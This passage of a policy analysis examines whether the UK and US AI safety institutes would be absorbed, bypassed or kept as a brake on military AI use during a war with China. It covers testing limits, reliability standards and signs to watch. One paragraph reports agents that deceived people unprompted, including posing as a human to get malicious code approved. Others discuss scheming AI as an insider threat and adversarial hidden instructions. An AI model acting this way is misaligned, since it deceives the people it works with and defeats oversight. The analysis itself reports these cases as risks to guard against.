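The rules for weapons may have changed by then. The Pentagon is due to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons under Trump's memorandum, according to Crowell & Moring. Other armies are already letting weapons act with less human control. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. War on the Rocks described this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. Each year of fighting would add to the pressure to use such weapons,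 because China would jam the radio links people need to control weapons remotely (inference).

### Absorbed, bypassed or kept as a limited brake

The institutes might become a technical service for defence and intelligence. This is most likely if ministers can redirect them without a new law, as they already can in both countries, and if the institutes can do something that military testers cannot. They partly meet the second condition, because UK AISI and CAISI have tested unreleased models from several competing developers, sometimes with the safeguards removed. The TRAINS Taskforce and the NIST consortium's group on intelligence analysis already provide channels for this work.

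A second possibility is that military offices do their own testing and ignore the institutes. This could happen without anyone deciding it, if the military has its own testers or is content to do without them. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board and his 30-day deadline for new models both push the Pentagon that way. Trump made assurance (checking that AI is reliable and under control) one of the four pillars of his memorandum, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that he didn't assign it to an office or direct any money to it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes the memorandum as putting speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance.

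Britain also has an alternative to UK AISI. The Ministry of Defence has piloted a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to the Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. Military teams can use it to shortlist models before testing them more thoroughly. A British officer would probably find its results more useful than UK AISI's because it measures models against defence requirements.

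The institutes could also survive in a limited role, slowing the release or use of a model that an enemy might steal, sabotage or turn against its users, or that might act outside human control. They would have no say over targets or strategy. They could slow a model only if their findings reached an official who had the power to act on them and saw the fault as a danger to his own side. A written rule would help, such as one requiring a test for hijacking before an AI agent can read enemy documents. Without one, a busy commander could ignore the warning.

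The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a stronger CAISI that would provide independent assessments and coordinate emergency response. Adopting this proposal would make the third outcome more likely. A CAISI with $10 million a year could hardly do both jobs in a war.

Security agencies could absorb some of an institute's work while the military bypassed it on other matters, and the institute could still have some restraining influence. CAISI, for example, might help the NSA with cyber tests, have no part in choosing the model that ranks targets, and persuade a developer to repair a backdoor. The military would probably bypass CAISI for most purposes in the first month, but a longer war would give security agencies time to absorb it. UK AISI has a better chance of keeping a limited restraining influence because it has more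 money and publishes more, and the Prime Minister has repeated its warnings. On these assumptions, Britain would also be doing less of the fighting than the United States.

### Why the institutes might speed up military use

The institutes already measure AI abilities that armed forces want. UK AISI has tested how far several models get in taking over a company network, and a cyber unit preparing to attack Chinese supply systems would want the same information. The institutes' researchers also know how to get the best performance from a model, which can save a military team weeks of trial and error. To help, they would only need to share the results of their existing work with the armed forces.

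The institutes also cannot block a model's use. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that UK AISI neither approves nor bans models, and CAISI's powers are no greater. If a test shows that a model would be dangerous in an enemy's hands, the armed forces have a reason to want it first. War on the Rocks argues for mandatory testing but accepts that safeguards may put a military at a disadvantage against an enemy that has none.

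Dropping the tests would not slow the military's adoption of AI much. The Pentagon can buy a model from OpenAI and try it on real work the same week. UK AISI's test network had no defenders, so a cyber unit could learn little from a good score about how a model would perform against a well-guarded Chinese network. The institutes can help the military use AI somewhat sooner and with better information, but most of the pressure to adopt it comes from elsewhere.

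### Why they might restrain it

Commanders have a selfish reason to listen to testers, because a weapon that fails can kill the people using it. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down two friendly aircraft. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, people were "in the loop" both times, but automation had helped keep them from understanding what the system was doing.

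Language models fail in ways that are hard to notice. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models invented answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from early 2025, and newer models may do much better. But as Kane and Chaudhry point out, an officer may still accept a confident answer with precise coordinates because it looks like the work of an expert.

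China would also look for weaknesses in American models. Its engineers can buy access to many commercial ones, or study similar open models, and spend months working out which hidden instructions fool them. An enemy who knows about a fault that appears once in 10,000 ordinary uses could trigger it every time. This is a stronger argument for testing than ordinary unreliability, because peacetime use would not reveal the fault.

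AI systems can also have faults that no enemy caused. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken deceptive actions that nobody had asked for. One invented online identities to pose as a human and get someone to approve malicious code, The Indian Express reported. The institute caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly. CNAS calls scheming by AI a new kind of insider threat for armed forces, since a system that has passed its security checks might still work against its users.

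These arguments give military officials a reason to repair a model or limit its tasks, but seldom to abandon it. Kane and Chaudhry expect soldiers to ignore systems they do not trust. A good test could therefore increase military use of a model by showing soldiers which jobs it does well.

### Whether defence standards are stricter

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, makes the most developed argument against using AI safety tests for military purposes. They object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering but dropped the standards behind them. They think this lets weak systems into the armed forces with "a veneer of safety".

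Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr gave technical experts the job of estimating how likely a system is to cause harm, and left society to decide, through its elected representatives and regulators, how much harm to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now do both. An engineer also cannot show that a system is safe in general, only for a particular task in a particular setting. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against specific requirements, whereas a typical AI benchmark tests a model on puzzles that may have nothing to do with its military use.

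They give safety integrity levels as an example of an established standard. Engineers set a level for a safety system, such as a valve that must close when pressure gets too high, according to how often it can be allowed to fail. The last column of the table adds the number of independent runs without a failure that testers would need before they could say, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system meets the weakest requirement for that level.

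| Level | Failures when called on | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 29,956 |

Ten perfect attempts on a cyber range would not be enough even for the lowest level. UK AISI never meant its cyber tests to show that a system meets such a level, but Khlaaf and Myers West count the institute among the bodies they criticize for taking a "capabilities evaluation" approach. They also criticize Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI, for taking this approach. Their criticism is fair wherever an official treats such a test as evidence that a system is fit for war.

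They also reject defending an imperfect AI system on the grounds that it makes fewer mistakes than a tired human analyst. AI fails in different and less predictable ways, they argue, so it should not be judged against an average human. This is harder to accept for a task such as sorting intelligence reports, which a headquarters has to get done somehow. It would be odd to reject a system that made half as many errors as the staff. Their argument is stronger for errors that people would not make, or that every copy of a system makes at the same moment.

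Many people in defence would reply that security bodies test more strictly than civilians because they bear the consequences. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* argues that safety and performance go together and that "good enough" is a liability in national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says rigorous benchmarking is even more essential in defence than in business. There is some evidence for this view, since the Pentagon tested each new version of Claude on realistic work, which is closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West want than most of the institutes' tests are.

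But the officials in Washington who set the deadlines don't suffer when a system fails. They have made it easier to waive tests and have sharply cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office. The reply is much more convincing for faults that quickly hurt American troops, such as a missile that hits the wrong aircraft, than for a strike on a foreign school.

Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably answer that strict defence standards exist and the Pentagon should apply them. That is compatible with the reply, which describes how security bodies behave when they follow their own rules. The disagreement is over whether they would follow those rules during a war. The institutes could help then by stating plainly which military uses their tests do not cover.

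### Signs to watch for

Outsiders could notice some changes before anyone announced them.

| Sign | Outcome it suggests |
|---|---|
| An institute hires mainly people who already have security clearances | Absorbed |
| Defence or intelligence agencies pay for most of its work | Absorbed |
| Its researchers publish with military laboratories on how to choose or improve models | Absorbed |
| The Pentagon's standard method for assessing models, due by June 2027, gives CAISI no role | Bypassed |
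| Several developers release major models without showing them to an institute first | Bypassed |
| Defence ministries expand their own testing while an institute loses staff | Bypassed |
| A military office delays or withdraws a system and cites an institute's finding | Limited brake |
| CAISI publishes reports on American models again | Limited brake |
| British ministers give UK AISI a formal part in reviewing serious AI incidents | Limited brake |

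If CAISI published little during the war, it would be hard to tell whether the NSA had absorbed it or everyone had stopped asking for its help. Its staff numbers would be a better guide, because they would rise if its secret work were useful and fall if nobody wanted its help. In Britain, DSIT promised in December 2025 to make UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* a regular publication. If the institute skipped an edition but kept hiring, it would probably be doing more work in secret.

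A delay to a model's public release would be weak evidence that an institute was restraining military use of AI, since the armed forces might already have the model. Stronger evidence would be a military unit's decision to stop using a system after a warning from an institute. Such a decision could stay secret for years, but might come out in a budget document, a court case or testimony to Congress.

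Two of these signs could appear before the war in this scenario begins. The Super Intelligence Force could report as early as February 2027, and its recommendations may settle where CAISI belongs. In Britain, Narayan has promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting and properly reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses, and the final text will show whether UK AISI has a right to see the evidence.
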